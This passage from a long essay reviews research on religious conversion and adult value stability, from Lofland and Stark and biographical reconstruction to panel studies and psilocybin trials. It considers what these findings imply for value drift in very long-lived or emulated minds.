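This is a strong conclusion to draw from five people. The researcher observed them only after they joined and relied on their own accounts of the earlier period. The researchers also called the later cycle of taking part and committing oneself the "engine" of conversion. Members had to perform the rituals before they believed in them, and one member who had supposedly let a spirit speak through her later confessed to the researcher that no spirit had been involved. Much of what changed was also factual belief about whether spirits exist and can talk to the living. A person may come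 to believe in spirits because of a wish for meaning that they have had all along.

Even if the researchers are right about the preparation, it may not help anyone predict a conversion. An observer who predicted one each time these people grew discontented and started searching would have been wrong nearly every time. Rambo points out that most people who are offered conversion refuse it. Lofland and Stark thought that the sect they studied had few, if any, advantages over other unusual religious groups in appealing to such people, except that it happened to be there. So a friend who watched a seeker closely might see that she was open to a new faith but not know when she would convert or to what.

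### How converts retell their past

Outsiders rarely record a conversion while it is happening. Warburg explains in *Theorising Conversion* that researchers therefore usually collect their data afterwards, and the sociologist James Beckford warned against trusting what converts say uncritically. This matters for the dispute about speed because most of the evidence for sudden conversion consists of converts' later accounts.

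Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, explain how converts' accounts can be inaccurate. Snow had taken part in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement recruiting in America, for a year and a half. Its converts had reinterpreted their earlier lives in the light of their new beliefs, a process he and Machalek call biographical reconstruction. A sixteen-year-old said that she used to be "really a bum." A couple who had thought they were happily married came to believe that illusions had hidden them from each other. Snow knew some converts well enough to notice that they exaggerated and sometimes made things up. He and Machalek did not regard this as lying, because the converts were trying to make their past fit what they now took to be the truth.

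Elmer's story shows the difference this could make. Four years after joining the sect, he said he had met Miss Lee after a desperate prayer for truth, on a day he never wanted to forget. He admitted that he had not fully understood her message at the time. But his testimony centres on the prayer and that single day, while Lofland and Stark's account includes a friend at the factory and many months of hesitation.

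Retelling can distort both the size and the speed of a change. Suppose a woman's concern with religion, on a scale from 0 to 10, rises from 4 to 8 over three years. She later remembers her old self as a 1 and dates the whole change to one evening in church. A researcher who relies on her memory will record a seven-point change in one evening instead of a four-point change over three years. Her church may encourage such a retelling. Rambo notes that people who want to join a group may, consciously or not, choose experiences for their testimony that match its requirements.

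Political converts retell their past too. The writer Arthur Koestler recalled that when he became a communist in 1931, after reading Marxist books, something clicked in his brain and the whole universe fell into a pattern. His memory may be accurate, but Snow and Machalek would treat it with the same caution as a Buddhist convert's, since they consider any convert's account of life before conversion suspect.

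Supporters of the gradual view often argue against the jump view by pointing out that converts reconstruct their biographies, but this also weakens their own evidence. Stout and Dein cite Snow and Phillips's observation in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980) that converts search their past for signs of discontent or crisis, and that their movements encourage them to do so. Converts to the sect that Lofland and Stark studied learned that spirits had been preparing them to see the truth. Someone who believes this will find a long preparation in almost any life, even if the change took a weekend. Biographical reconstruction is a good reason to distrust stories of sudden conversion, but it doesn't show that the conversions were slow. To find out how quickly people changed, researchers need records that those people made beforehand.

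### Learning to love music

The philosopher Agnes Callard makes a different case for gradual change, one that does not depend on anyone's memory. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), she asks how people can be responsible for acquiring a new value, adapting a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose a man who values his health comes to value exercise because it will keep him healthy. His new value follows from an old one, so he has only worked out what he was already committed to. Now suppose he wakes up after a head injury with a passion for gambling. That value is new, but he did not bring it about. It seems, then, that either the value is not really new or the person did not create it. Callard argues that people cannot create a value by approving of it either, since they have to judge it by the values they already have.

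Agnes Callard argues that people can work towards a value they only partly grasp. For example, a woman suspects that there is something wonderful in classical music but can't yet hear it. She signs up for a class and wants her teacher's approval. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't back out and go to a film, and she pinches herself there to stay awake. Someone who already loved the music wouldn't need to do any of this. Callard calls the process aspiration and the woman's reason for going a proleptic reason. One side of this reason appeals to her as she is now, such as the friend's company. The other side is the value of the music itself, which she will fully understand only if she succeeds.

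Callard thinks the dilemma arises because people assume that the earlier self must set the standard for the later one. In her view, the woman's efforts succeed or fail by the standard of the music lover she is trying to become, and pinching herself makes sense only as a step towards listening without needing to. Her love of music is new because nothing she valued before implied it, but it is still her own achievement because her partial grasp of music's value guided her to it. Her present desires cause her to go to the concert, so the future does not cause the past, but her later appreciation of the music makes those desires good ones.

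Callard compares a person to a boat that its sailors have to rebuild at sea. Working plank by plank, they could turn a rowing boat into a warship. Sudden experiences can contribute to this kind of change, but usually only at the start. An overwhelming first concert might interest someone in music, but it would take years of listening for that interest to become a passion. The aspirant also depends on teachers and companions who already love what she is learning to love, much as Lofland and Stark's converts depended on their new friends.

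The argument shows that people can acquire new values gradually and by their own efforts, but not how often they do. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, suspects that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives, overestimate how many changes fit the account. She imagines someone who gets up early to exercise because no other time is free, starts waking early on other days too, and is surprised that she has become a morning person. The change is gradual, but the person never aspired to it. Thomason also doubts that people can easily tell trying to like something from pretending to like it. The spiritualists who spoke for the dead before they believed in spirits may have had this difficulty.

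Callard holds that people can aspire only to something good, so a would-be gangster may be ambitious but can't be an aspirant. Thomason finds this conception of the good too narrow. On Callard's definition, a recruit who slowly taught himself to admire violence would not be aspiring either, even if he had mentors, practice and a sense of his own shortcomings, exactly as the music student does. An observer could not tell from the slowness of a change, or the effort behind it, whether it was for the better.

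### Conversions that nobody prepared for

Some people report changes they neither sought nor expected. James's Oxford graduate, for example, said he was not thinking about God at the time. Callard herself allows that an accidental experience may sometimes be enough to explain a person's new values.

A defender of the gradual view could answer that the graduate was a clergyman's son who had spent years drinking, and that an observer who knew him well would have seen trouble coming. That may be true, but if we assume that every conversion without visible preparation had hidden preparation, no conversion could ever count against the view. To be testable, the view has to predict, for instance, that regular questionnaires would show a convert's values moving well before the day they say everything changed. And if the preparation is hidden even from the convert, the people who rely on them get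 no warning.

Gradual causes may also produce a sudden change. In the cusp model, pressure on the student builds up slowly while his attitude hardly moves, and then his attitude changes suddenly. Lofland and Stark's evidence about friendship and loosened ties is mostly about the build-up. They could be right that the causes of conversion take months or years to accumulate, and James could still be right that what a person cares about most can change in an afternoon.

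### How long is "gradual"?

In an eighty-year life, few people would call a five-year conversion sudden, because the convert's friends would have dozens of chances to notice it and argue. In a ten-thousand-year life, those five years would be the same share as about two weeks in an eighty-year life.

The convert still lives through all five years, however long the rest of her life may be, and has that long to reconsider. But an outside observer running at a slower speed has less time to notice the change. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, the five years pass in about 44 hours of calendar time, so an overseer who left on Friday evening could come back on Monday morning to find the conversion complete. Checking once per subjective year would mean checking about every nine hours. Companions running at the convert's speed would have the full five years to notice, provided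 that she did not drift away from them, as Lofland and Stark's converts often did from their old friends, and that they did not convert too.

Averaging over a long record can hide such a change as well. Suppose a mind's concern with religion shifts by seven points on a ten-point scale during a five-year conversion once every five hundred years, and stays steady in between. The average change is 0.014 points a year. A forecaster who treated this average as a steady drift would expect a change of 0.07 points in any five years. The actual change would be zero in most five-year periods and seven points during the conversion.

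Slow conversions can still happen many times in a very long life. A mind that underwent a five-year conversion once every five hundred years would spend only one percent of its time converting, but it would go through twenty conversions in ten thousand years.

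## The case that adult values settle

A mind would keep converting every five hundred years only if it stayed open to conversion as it aged. According to the settling view, it would become less open, because adults tend to return to their old values after a disturbance. The best evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions several times instead of relying on converts' memories.

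### Lasting changes and temporary wobbles

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how people come to give different answers over time. Imagine that an interviewer asks a woman every two years whether working mothers can be as close to their children as mothers who stay at home. In the active updating model, she starts from her last answer and adjusts it for whatever she has seen since. If a new colleague with small children changes her mind, that becomes her starting point for the next interview. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way, which formed before the study began. The colleague may sway her this year, but the effect doesn't last. In symbols:

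- Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ
- Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here yₜ is her answer at time t, vₜ is whatever influences her at that time, and U is her settled tendency.

It takes at least three interviews to tell the models apart. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people are settled, the first two answers are equally good guides, and their average is the best prediction. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted this equation:

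expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

The constant α allows for a general shift in answers. The number φ is 0.5 if people are settled and rises towards 1 as more of the changes last. The number β measures how consistently people answer and is zero if they answer at random.

They applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each panel three times over four years. Seventy-five of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

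One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had lastingly changed their minds, about half, or 129, would be expected to give the new answer again at the third interview. Kiley and Vaisey found that 147 did, which is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample. That estimate may be too low, because some of the expected 129 could also have changed for good. If everyone who had really changed kept the new answer, and half of the others happened to repeat it, the number rises to 37, or 1.6 percent of the sample.

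Changes lasted longer when something outside the person supported them. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who expect to see her next Sunday. Church attendance, party membership and socializing in bars therefore showed more lasting change than private opinions did. Views on gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing theirs.

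The results on age only partly support the view that adult values settle. Of the 108 questions that showed some lasting change, 14 showed more of it among younger adults. A few of these, including political ideology and trust in other people, showed no sign of lasting change after the age of 30. But older people changed more on eight questions, including how often they took part in religious activities. The other 86 showed no consistent difference by age. Much of the settling may have happened before 18, the youngest age in the survey.

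### Longer studies and smaller changes

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley ran a stricter test on the same questions. They checked which model better fitted all three answers, rather than only predicting the third. Treating each panel separately gave them 536 data sets. The settled model did better in 71 percent of these and active updating in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. But the behaviour closest to conversion was religious behaviour, such as church attendance, and half of the data sets on it showed active updating, the highest share for any subject.

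Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. The sociologist Lersch (2023) used panels from five countries that lasted between 3 and 36 years, with a model in which each person's answers could rise or fall in a straight line over time. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that Lersch's model fitted best on 297 of 428 questions, the settled model on 112, and the active updating model on none. So adults do change lastingly on most subjects, but only by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would be one point on an IQ scale.

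Edelmann and colleagues argued that researchers should measure how much adults change rather than ask whether they do. They analyzed 609 questions from seven surveys, setting aside measurement error and short-lived fluctuation. On the median question, about 9 percent of the remaining variation came from people changing during the study, and the rest came from differences that existed when it began. The largest share due to change on any question was 26 percent.

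For someone who lives to eighty, changes this small hardly matter. But over a thousand years, a person who moved 0.07 standard deviations in the same direction every decade would end up seven standard deviations away, further than almost any two people differ today. If the direction varied at random each decade, the typical distance would be only about 0.7 standard deviations. Only a set point would keep the total small no matter how long the person lived, and a 36-year study can't easily distinguish a set point from very slow wandering.

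Averages can also hide rare jumps. If one adult in a hundred changed their values completely every two years, the averages would barely move. Yet a mind that kept facing that risk would change completely about once every two hundred years. Lersch's method counts such a person as having changed, but it models the change as steady even if it was sudden. Some of the most dramatic cases may also be missing from the data, since a recruit who moves into a communal house is unlikely to keep answering surveys. Vaisey and Kiley had no particular reason to think that changeable people drop out more often, but they acknowledged that if they do, the results would understate lasting change.

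### The ages at which people change religion

Starbuck's ordinary converts were mostly teenagers, and the newest American figures also show most people switching religion young, though often as late as about thirty. In the Pew Research Center report *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found that 35 percent of American adults had switched from their childhood religion, or from having none. Of those who had switched, 85 percent said they did so by age 30, and 46 percent as children or teenagers. A survey of all adults will exaggerate this pattern, because a 25-year-old has had no chance to switch at 60. But people over 65, who have had that chance, were also far more likely to have switched before 30 than after.

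To estimate roughly how steep the fall is, suppose that 35 people in a hundred switch by the age of eighty, 30 of them before they are thirty. Among those who have not yet switched, the chance of doing so is then about 1.2 percent a year before thirty and 0.15 percent a year afterwards, or about an eighth as high. In a life lasting centuries, the total share of people who switch would depend heavily on whether that yearly chance kept falling.

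Most of the early switchers were leaving religion altogether. Of those who went from a religion to none, 53 percent left before age 18, compared with about three in ten of those who moved to a new religion or joined one for the first time. Adopting a worldview therefore seems to happen later than dropping one.

Alper and colleagues counted people as switchers if their present religion differed from the one they grew up in. This is a sensible measure of membership, but it misses many changes in values. Someone who left the church for twenty years and then came back does not count as a switcher, and neither does a Methodist who became a Baptist. James's Oxford graduate might not have counted either, because he was a clergyman's son.

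The psychologists Neal Krause and Gail Ironson asked people twice whether they were religious, spiritual, both or neither. The John Templeton Foundation reports that about a quarter gave a different answer after seven years, and that older people were less likely to give up an identity. In *Characterizing Change in Religious and Spiritual Identity*, a study of 313 African American adults, half had changed their answer after an average of two and a half years. They included people over 55, many of whom had gone from "religious" to "religious and spiritual". It seems unlikely that half of the adults in the study had acquired new core values so quickly. A person can start calling herself spiritual without caring about anything new, and nobody can tell from two interviews whether a new label will last.

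Studies that cover most of adult life have mixed results. The sociologist Michele Dillon and the psychologist Paul Wink compared what people in their seventies said about their faith with what the same people had said in their teens and in middle age. According to Religion News Service, they found that religiosity dipped in midlife and then returned to about its early-adult level. This pattern would be expected if people have a set point, but an average can return to its old level even if many individuals do not return to theirs.

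Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2022), by contrast, found that belief in God, prayer and attendance at services all rose throughout adulthood, mostly between about 55 and 80, after allowing for the decline of religion in the Netherlands. The total rise was moderate, at 0.36 to 0.57 standard deviations. Their paper, *Secularization Trends Obscure Developmental Changes in Religiosity*, used eleven waves of data on more than 14,000 Dutch people.

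This is weaker evidence against settling than it seems. People age one year with each calendar year, so the researchers could separate ageing from secularization only by comparing people of different ages. Today's eighty-year-olds may be more religious because they grew up in a more religious country. The country's decline in religiosity is a more serious problem for the settling view. Belief in God fell by 0.06 points per wave on a scale from 0 to 5, more than four times the estimated yearly rise from ageing, and religiosity fell in every demographic group. If adults have a set point, it seems to move with their society.

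### Leaving a movement is not the same as going back

Demanding religious movements lose most of their recruits. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker reported on roughly a thousand people who attended the British Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years, so fewer than about fifty of the thousand were still members by then. People also leave demanding faiths they grew up in. Alper and colleagues found that 54 percent of Americans raised as Latter-day Saints still identify as such, compared with 70 percent of those raised Protestant.

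Supporters of the settling view can say that most recruits go through a temporary change in values rather than a lasting one. That would follow if people who leave a movement returned to their old values, but membership figures can't show whether they do. For example, a student who cared mostly about his friends and his football team may join a movement, become disillusioned after eighteen months, and come home caring about neither football nor the movement.

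The John Templeton Foundation tells the story of Gudrun and Werner, a German couple who left the Jehovah's Witnesses after the world failed to end in 1975. They joined the regional Protestant church when their daughter was born, and later moved to a charismatic congregation, which they also left. At 79, Werner belonged to no congregation and no longer believed that God was almighty. Gudrun, at 83, went to a women's Bible study group and believed in a God of infinite love rather than one who punishes. Neither had gone back to an earlier faith, and most of these changes happened when they were well past thirty.

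The psychologists Heinz Streib and Ralph Hood have interviewed hundreds of people who left religious groups in Germany and the United States. Many of them kept some spiritual beliefs or looked for new ones. But in later data from this research, Chen and Streib found in *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion* that religion tended to become irrelevant over the years to people who had given it up, though there were some signs that it left a residue. People may go on changing for a long time after they leave, and not necessarily towards what they valued before they joined.

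### Why change might become rarer

Religious switching falls sharply enough after thirty to need an explanation. People's brains may become less flexible, their jobs and families may hold them in place, or those who change easily may have done so already. Separating these effects matters little for an ordinary life, in which all three can happen at once, but it matters a great deal for a mind that does not age and outlives its friends.

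Older people may learn more slowly from new experiences and fit them into their existing self-image. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social Emotional Trait Development* (2025) notes that they also tend to become less open-minded. That could reduce religious change in particular, because Chen and Streib found that openness to experience predicted deconversion about eight years later. If biological ageing explains the decline, an emulation that did not age would stay as changeable as the original was when scanned. A copy of a 25-year-old might remain as open to conversion as a 25-year-old for a thousand years, so copying a 70-year-old would be safer.

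But older people seem able to change when they try. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, put 165 adults aged 19 to 78 through an eight-week course meant to make them calmer and more outgoing. The researchers had expected younger participants to change more, but the older ones changed about as much and put more effort into the course. The study had fewer than the 220 participants the researchers wanted, so it could have missed a modest difference, and learning to stay calm is very different from adopting a new faith. Still, it suggests that older people are more likely to lack the occasion or the wish to change than the ability. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, likewise found in data on 166,971 people that average personality traits shift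 over a lifetime as much as, and often more than, life satisfaction or income.

A mind could also become rigid because it has learned so much, even if its hardware never decays. Hanson expects something close to this of emulations. In that case, keeping the brain young would not prevent rigidity, and the risk of conversion might keep falling for centuries.

By their thirties, many people have a spouse, colleagues and friends who would object if they joined a sect. Most of Lofland and Stark's converts had nobody close enough to hold them back. If such ties explain why conversion becomes less common with age, people would become more susceptible again whenever they lost them. A mind that outlived its spouse, profession and country would be back in the position of a student in a strange town, perhaps many times over. Its designers could reduce this risk, for instance by giving it lasting companions.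 But after a conversion, those companions would also hold it to its new values, just as new friends at church keep a newcomer attending.

Retirement and widowhood partly test this explanation, since they remove some of the strongest ties. Few people in the Pew survey switched religion late in life, which counts against it, although retired people usually keep their children and old friends. A study of 4,776 young Germans, described in PsyPost's *Personality stays mostly the same after moving up in social class*, also found that entering a new social world had little effect on personality. But people can keep the same temperament while their values change greatly.

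*Those who change easily have already changed.* Suppose that 30 people in 100 convert easily and the other 70 hardly ever convert. By the age of 40, nearly all of the 30 will have converted, so first conversions will be rare after that, even though nobody has become more resistant with age. The decline would then result from counting only first changes. The easily converted would go on changing, like Gudrun and Werner, but a survey that compares childhood religion with present religion would record all their changes as a single switch.

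Chen and Streib's results give this explanation some support. On average eight years before they reported leaving their religion, people who later left were already more open to experience, less extraverted, less religious and less likely to have good relationships with others than those who stayed. But poor relationships fit the explanation from social ties just as well, and the people who were less religious may already have been leaving gradually, as the gradual view would predict.

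If sorting is the main cause, a very long life would not make anyone less prone to abrupt value change, and each copied mind would keep its original's risk. Those choosing whom to copy would want someone who has kept the same values through many chances to change them. A person of sixty whose values have never changed might not qualify, because she may never have been tempted to change them.

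## What studies that follow converts over time have found

The best evidence on whether values change abruptly should come from people who answered questionnaires before they converted and kept answering them afterwards. Few such studies exist, because researchers can't know in advance who will convert and so have to question many people who never will.

### Churchgoing before belief

One of the largest of these studies, *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2023), used eleven yearly waves of a Dutch survey. Of about 20,000 adults, 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. Converts went to church and prayed more often as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not grow. Among those who left, belief and practice declined before, during and after leaving.

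The converts' behaviour supports the gradual view, because they started going to church more often before they converted. Lofland and Stark's recruits also took part before they were convinced. But the researchers counted changes of affiliation as conversions, so some of the Dutch converts may have believed in God all along and joined a church without changing their values.

Personality changed only a little. Around the time of conversion, converts became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable, which the researchers had not expected. People who left became slightly less agreeable, conscientious and open to experience. Neither group became happier or unhappier. The main weakness for the present question is that the researchers tracked traits, beliefs, practices and well-being, but not values. A person's values can change a lot while traits such as shyness and tidiness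 stay the same.

Samantha Stronge and colleagues (2021) studied a New Zealand panel of 31,604 people over nine years. According to Patheos, converts' personalities did not change before they converted, but afterwards they scored higher on conscientiousness, neuroticism and honesty-humility, a trait that includes modesty and a lack of greed. People who left religion became less agreeable and higher in honesty-humility before they left. The studies in both countries found that converts became more prone to negative emotions and that leavers became less agreeable.

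A lack of greed is close to a value, so the New Zealand result gives some support to the idea that conversion changes what people care about. The result doesn't establish Patheos's conclusion that the changes last at least nine years, because a person who converted in the seventh year could have been in the study for only two more, and people joined and left the panel throughout.

### Forty-six converts in Hong Kong and Macau

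Hui, Cheung and colleagues, in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, did measure values. They recruited Chinese volunteers through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements, and asked about their religion six times over three years. Of 455 people who were not Christians at the start, 46 had become Protestants by the end. These converts were about 24 years old on average, and all but two had no religion before converting. They were compared with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never became Christians. Both groups resembled the converts in age, sex, education and income.

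All participants rated the importance of ten kinds of value at the first and last waves. Over the three years, the converts came to care more about tradition and benevolence, meaning the welfare of people close to them, and less about achievement and conformity. Other Christians valued conformity more than the converts did, so this drop widened the gap between them. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a secular society takes some willingness to stand out, and they expect the converts to value conformity more again as their new church friends influence them.

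These changes were modest on average. Whether people were converts, lifelong Christians or non-Christians explained 3.5 to 5.7 percent of the variation in how much they changed on these four values. If the individual changes followed a bell curve, the published results imply that about two-thirds of converts came to value benevolence more and a third less. Nearly four in ten non-Christians would also have come to value it more.

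Tradition showed the biggest effect, but its scale was one of the least reliable. Researchers check a scale's reliability by seeing whether people who score high on one of its questions also score high on the others. On the usual index, where 1 is perfect, the benevolence scale scored 0.83 and the tradition scale only 0.35.

Because the researchers measured values only at the beginning and the end, the results can't show whether a convert's values moved before, during or after the conversion. By the last wave, some of the converts may have been Christians for two years and others for a few weeks.

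The converts' initial values and personalities did not predict their conversion, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a questionnaire to choose a mind to copy. Having religious friends did not predict conversion either. This seems to contradict Lofland and Stark, but the researchers asked about friends only in the first wave, and Greil and Rudy had found that the bonds that matter usually form after someone meets the group. The one clear predictor was the belief that there is only one true religion.

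The researchers had only 46 converts, so they could easily have missed weaker predictors. *Big Five Personality and religiosity* used data on 44,485 Germans over twelve years and linked agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness to changes in how often people attended services.

### A week at camp

Young Life, an evangelistic Christian organization, ends its summer camps by inviting teenagers to commit or recommit their lives to God, which makes the camps a natural place to look for sudden change. *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life* (Schnitker, Barrett and Emmons, 2014) surveyed 137 Western European campers in the two weeks before camp, on the way home and about a year later. Of the 134 who answered on the way home, 2 reported a first commitment and 42 a recommitment.

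Only 45 campers completed all three questionnaires. Ten of them had recommitted and none had committed for the first time, so the study provides almost no evidence about new converts. It does test whether an emotional week has a lasting effect on teenagers who already have some faith. Recommitting at camp was almost unrelated to how much a teenager's religious commitment changed over the following year (a correlation of 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A year later, 27 percent of campers did not know whether they had made a first commitment at camp.

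After adjusting for starting levels, the ten who recommitted had better later psychological well-being than the others, so the week may have done them some good. With so few people, Schnitker and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect on religious commitment. But the result is a reason not to count conversions on the day they happen, since about a third of the teenagers would have reported a turning point in their lives if asked as they left camp.

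### Leaving takes years

People who leave a religion have usually been less attached to it than those who stay, long before they leave. Chen and Streib surveyed 502 people roughly eight years before and eight years after some of them left. Those who left scored lower on every measure of religiosity before, during and after leaving, and from the start they had less confidence in their religion's texts and teachings. After leaving, they were also more inclined to enjoy difficult thinking. *Predicting deconversion* (Streib and Chen, 2024) found that a weaker sense of purpose and lower self-acceptance also tended to precede leaving, although the results varied between the three survey waves.

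This and the decline among Dutch leavers fit the gradual view better than anything in the studies of converts. But an interval of eight years is far too long to show how fast anyone changed. A man whose faith weakened slightly one year and collapsed overnight five years later would look much like someone who lost it steadily. Long intervals also give participants more time to drop out. Many had done so when researchers at Bielefeld University followed up their original deconversion study ten years later, and the team could re-interview 53.

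### The same temperament with different goals

In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the earlier research and concluded that conversion barely changes basic traits such as extraversion and emotional stability. But it can profoundly change people's goals, attitudes and behaviour, as well as their identity and their sense of what life is for. They thought this was true of both sudden and gradual conversions. They acknowledged that most of the research relied on converts' memories or compared different people at a single time.

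Later studies mostly suggest that conversion has little effect on personality traits. The changes in the Netherlands were small, and in Hong Kong and Macau converts' personalities changed no differently from anyone else's. Comparing such studies with people's recollections shows how badly memory can mislead. Halama and Lačná (2011) asked converts and people close to them what the converts had been like before. By these accounts, converts had become more emotionally stable, extraverted, agreeable and conscientious. In the Dutch data, which people supplied at the time, emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness fell slightly.

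The claim about goals and identity has much less support. Hui and colleagues found that values changed while traits did not, as Paloutzian and colleagues would predict, but the average change was too small to call "profound". The converts in these studies did not answer questions about their identity both before and after converting, so the evidence that identity changes still comes mostly from what people remember.

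If this pattern holds, a personality test would be a poor way to detect conversion. An emulated manager could adopt a new cause, work just as hard for it, and score the same on conscientiousness as before.

### Changes that people remember as sudden

The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca gave the name "quantum change" to sudden, deep and lasting transformations like Scrooge's in *A Christmas Carol*. Through a newspaper story in Albuquerque, New Mexico, they found 55 people who said they had experienced one. They interviewed them and asked them to rank a list of values as they would have before the experience and as they did now. The men said they had once put wealth first, followed by adventure and achievement, but now put spirituality first, followed by personal peace. About ten years later, roughly half of the original group took part in a follow-up and reported that the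 changes had lasted.

If these accounts are accurate, they describe jumps that meet the criteria of size, speed and persistence. But these people came forward because they had such a story to tell, so we can't infer from their accounts how common such jumps are. They also ranked their old values from memory, and biographical reconstruction may have made their former selves look greedier than they were. The follow-up is better evidence that the new values last, though someone whose transformation had worn off might have been less willing to talk about it again.

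In *Spiritual Conversion*, Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) compared three groups among 130 Christian students: those who had gone through a spiritual conversion, those who had gradually become more religious, and those who had not changed. The first two groups both reported clearly more change than the third, but their questionnaire answers did not differ strongly from each other. The students were relying on memory. Still, if a gradual change can feel as large afterwards as a sudden one, how large people remember a change being does not show how quickly it happened.

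### Dramatic experiences on a known date

Trials of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, avoid part of this problem because researchers know when the experience will happen, can question people beforehand, and can choose at random who receives the drug. But the trials have measured several things, and a change in personality or in beliefs about reality need not be a change in values.

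In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) studied 59 patients with moderate to severe depression. Thirty took two strong doses of psilocybin three weeks apart. The other 29 took two tiny doses of psilocybin, plus the common antidepressant escitalopram every day for six weeks. All the patients had psychological support. After six weeks, both groups were less neurotic, less impulsive, more agreeable and more open to experience. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and none was larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which would be about three points on an IQ test. Among the 46 patients who replied six months later, neuroticism was still lower in both groups.

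The more dramatic treatment did not clearly change personality more than the ordinary one, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. People recovering from depression may also be returning to their usual selves, as the settling view would predict.

The evidence of lasting change is better for beliefs. Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, questioned people before and after they used psychedelic drugs. On average, participants moved away from the view that everything is physical, and most of the changes in belief were still there six months later. But someone who comes to think that consciousness pervades the universe may not want different things as a result.

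There is very little evidence about values themselves. Weiss and colleagues describe an earlier trial of psilocybin for depression that found a rise in a part of openness that measures how liberal or conservative people are. But everyone in the trial knew they were taking psilocybin, which may have raised their hopes and influenced their answers. Fourteen months after taking psilocybin in a Johns Hopkins University trial led by Roland Griffiths, more than half of 36 healthy volunteers still ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. But an experience can be that meaningful without changing someone's values, as when a wedding or a birth confirms what they already cared about.

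Even a trial that found large changes in values would show only that a strong drug, taken with hours of professional support, can change what people care about, not how often such changes happen in everyday life.

### What a yearly questionnaire cannot show

Suppose a woman fills in a questionnaire every January. One year she scores 2 out of 10 for how much she cares about religion, and the next year she scores 9. She may have changed on a single day in June, or a little every week from February to December. Her scores would be the same either way, and better questions wouldn't help because nobody asked her anything in between.

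A yearly survey of many converts could, in principle, reveal a little about how long conversion takes. If conversions typically took ten months, about five converts in six would be partway through when a questionnaire arrived and would have an in-between score in that wave, whereas almost none would if conversions took a day. But this works only when the change is much larger than ordinary fluctuation, and a person who changed in two separate jumps would also have an in-between score if surveyed between them.

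If a scale is as reliable as the benevolence scale in Hong Kong and Macau, measurement error will make about four people in ten appear to move by half a standard deviation or more between two questionnaires, even if nobody has changed. A researcher could be fairly confident that a particular person had changed only if their score moved by at least about 1.1 standard deviations. At the summer camps, 9 of the 45 teenagers rose by at least half a standard deviation in religious commitment over the year, and 11 fell by at least as much. Some of those 20 had probably not changed.

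Researchers usually deal with such noise by averaging over a group, but averages can hide jumps among individual converts. If 46 converts gain an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, each may have gained half a point, or four may have jumped six points each while the other 42 stayed where they were. Hui and colleagues found that converts were no more likely than others to shift by half a standard deviation on a trait or on a general belief about the world. They did not run this check on values, where large individual shifts would matter most.

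People can also change in opposite directions. In a study described in The Psychologist, anxiety fell for some people leaving their faith but not for others. The researchers warned against theories that assume everyone who leaves changes in the same way. If half of a group came to care much more about their careers and the other half much less, the group's average would not change.

Averages can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a third of the Dutch converts suddenly became regular churchgoers three years before joining a church, another third two years before, and the rest one year before. Average attendance would rise steadily even though each person changed suddenly. So the rise that Bleidorn and colleagues found shows that behaviour often changes before affiliation does, but it can't show that any one person changed slowly.

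Yearly surveys would also usually miss a brief dip in converts' sense of purpose. A 1981 study by Paloutzian, which Schnitker and colleagues summarize, suggests that converts may go through such a dip. People who had converted within the past week reported a very strong sense of purpose. Those who had converted a month earlier reported no more purpose than non-converts, and those who had converted six months earlier were in between. Each group was made up of different people, so the dip may be a coincidence.

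Surveying people more often helps only if the data are sound. Grupa and Zarzycka (2025), in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, surveyed 268 pupils three times, six months apart. How important religion was to a pupil in one wave barely predicted how important it was in the next, with correlations of 0.13 and −0.01. A mistake in matching questionnaires to pupils would explain this better than nearly every pupil's faith changing twice in a year. The pupils' general tendency to feel anxious, which is normally quite stable, was just as unpredictable between waves. Within each wave, their answers were consistent, so they weren't answering at random. Anyone searching a data set for abrupt changes has to rule out matching errors first, because they look the same in the data as real changes.

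### A study that could catch a jump

Researchers can look for changes after a shock with a known date. The earthquake that struck Christchurch in February 2011 fell between the 2009 and 2011 waves of a large New Zealand survey, so researchers could compare people who had lived through it with people elsewhere. But the waves were too far apart to show when any one person changed.

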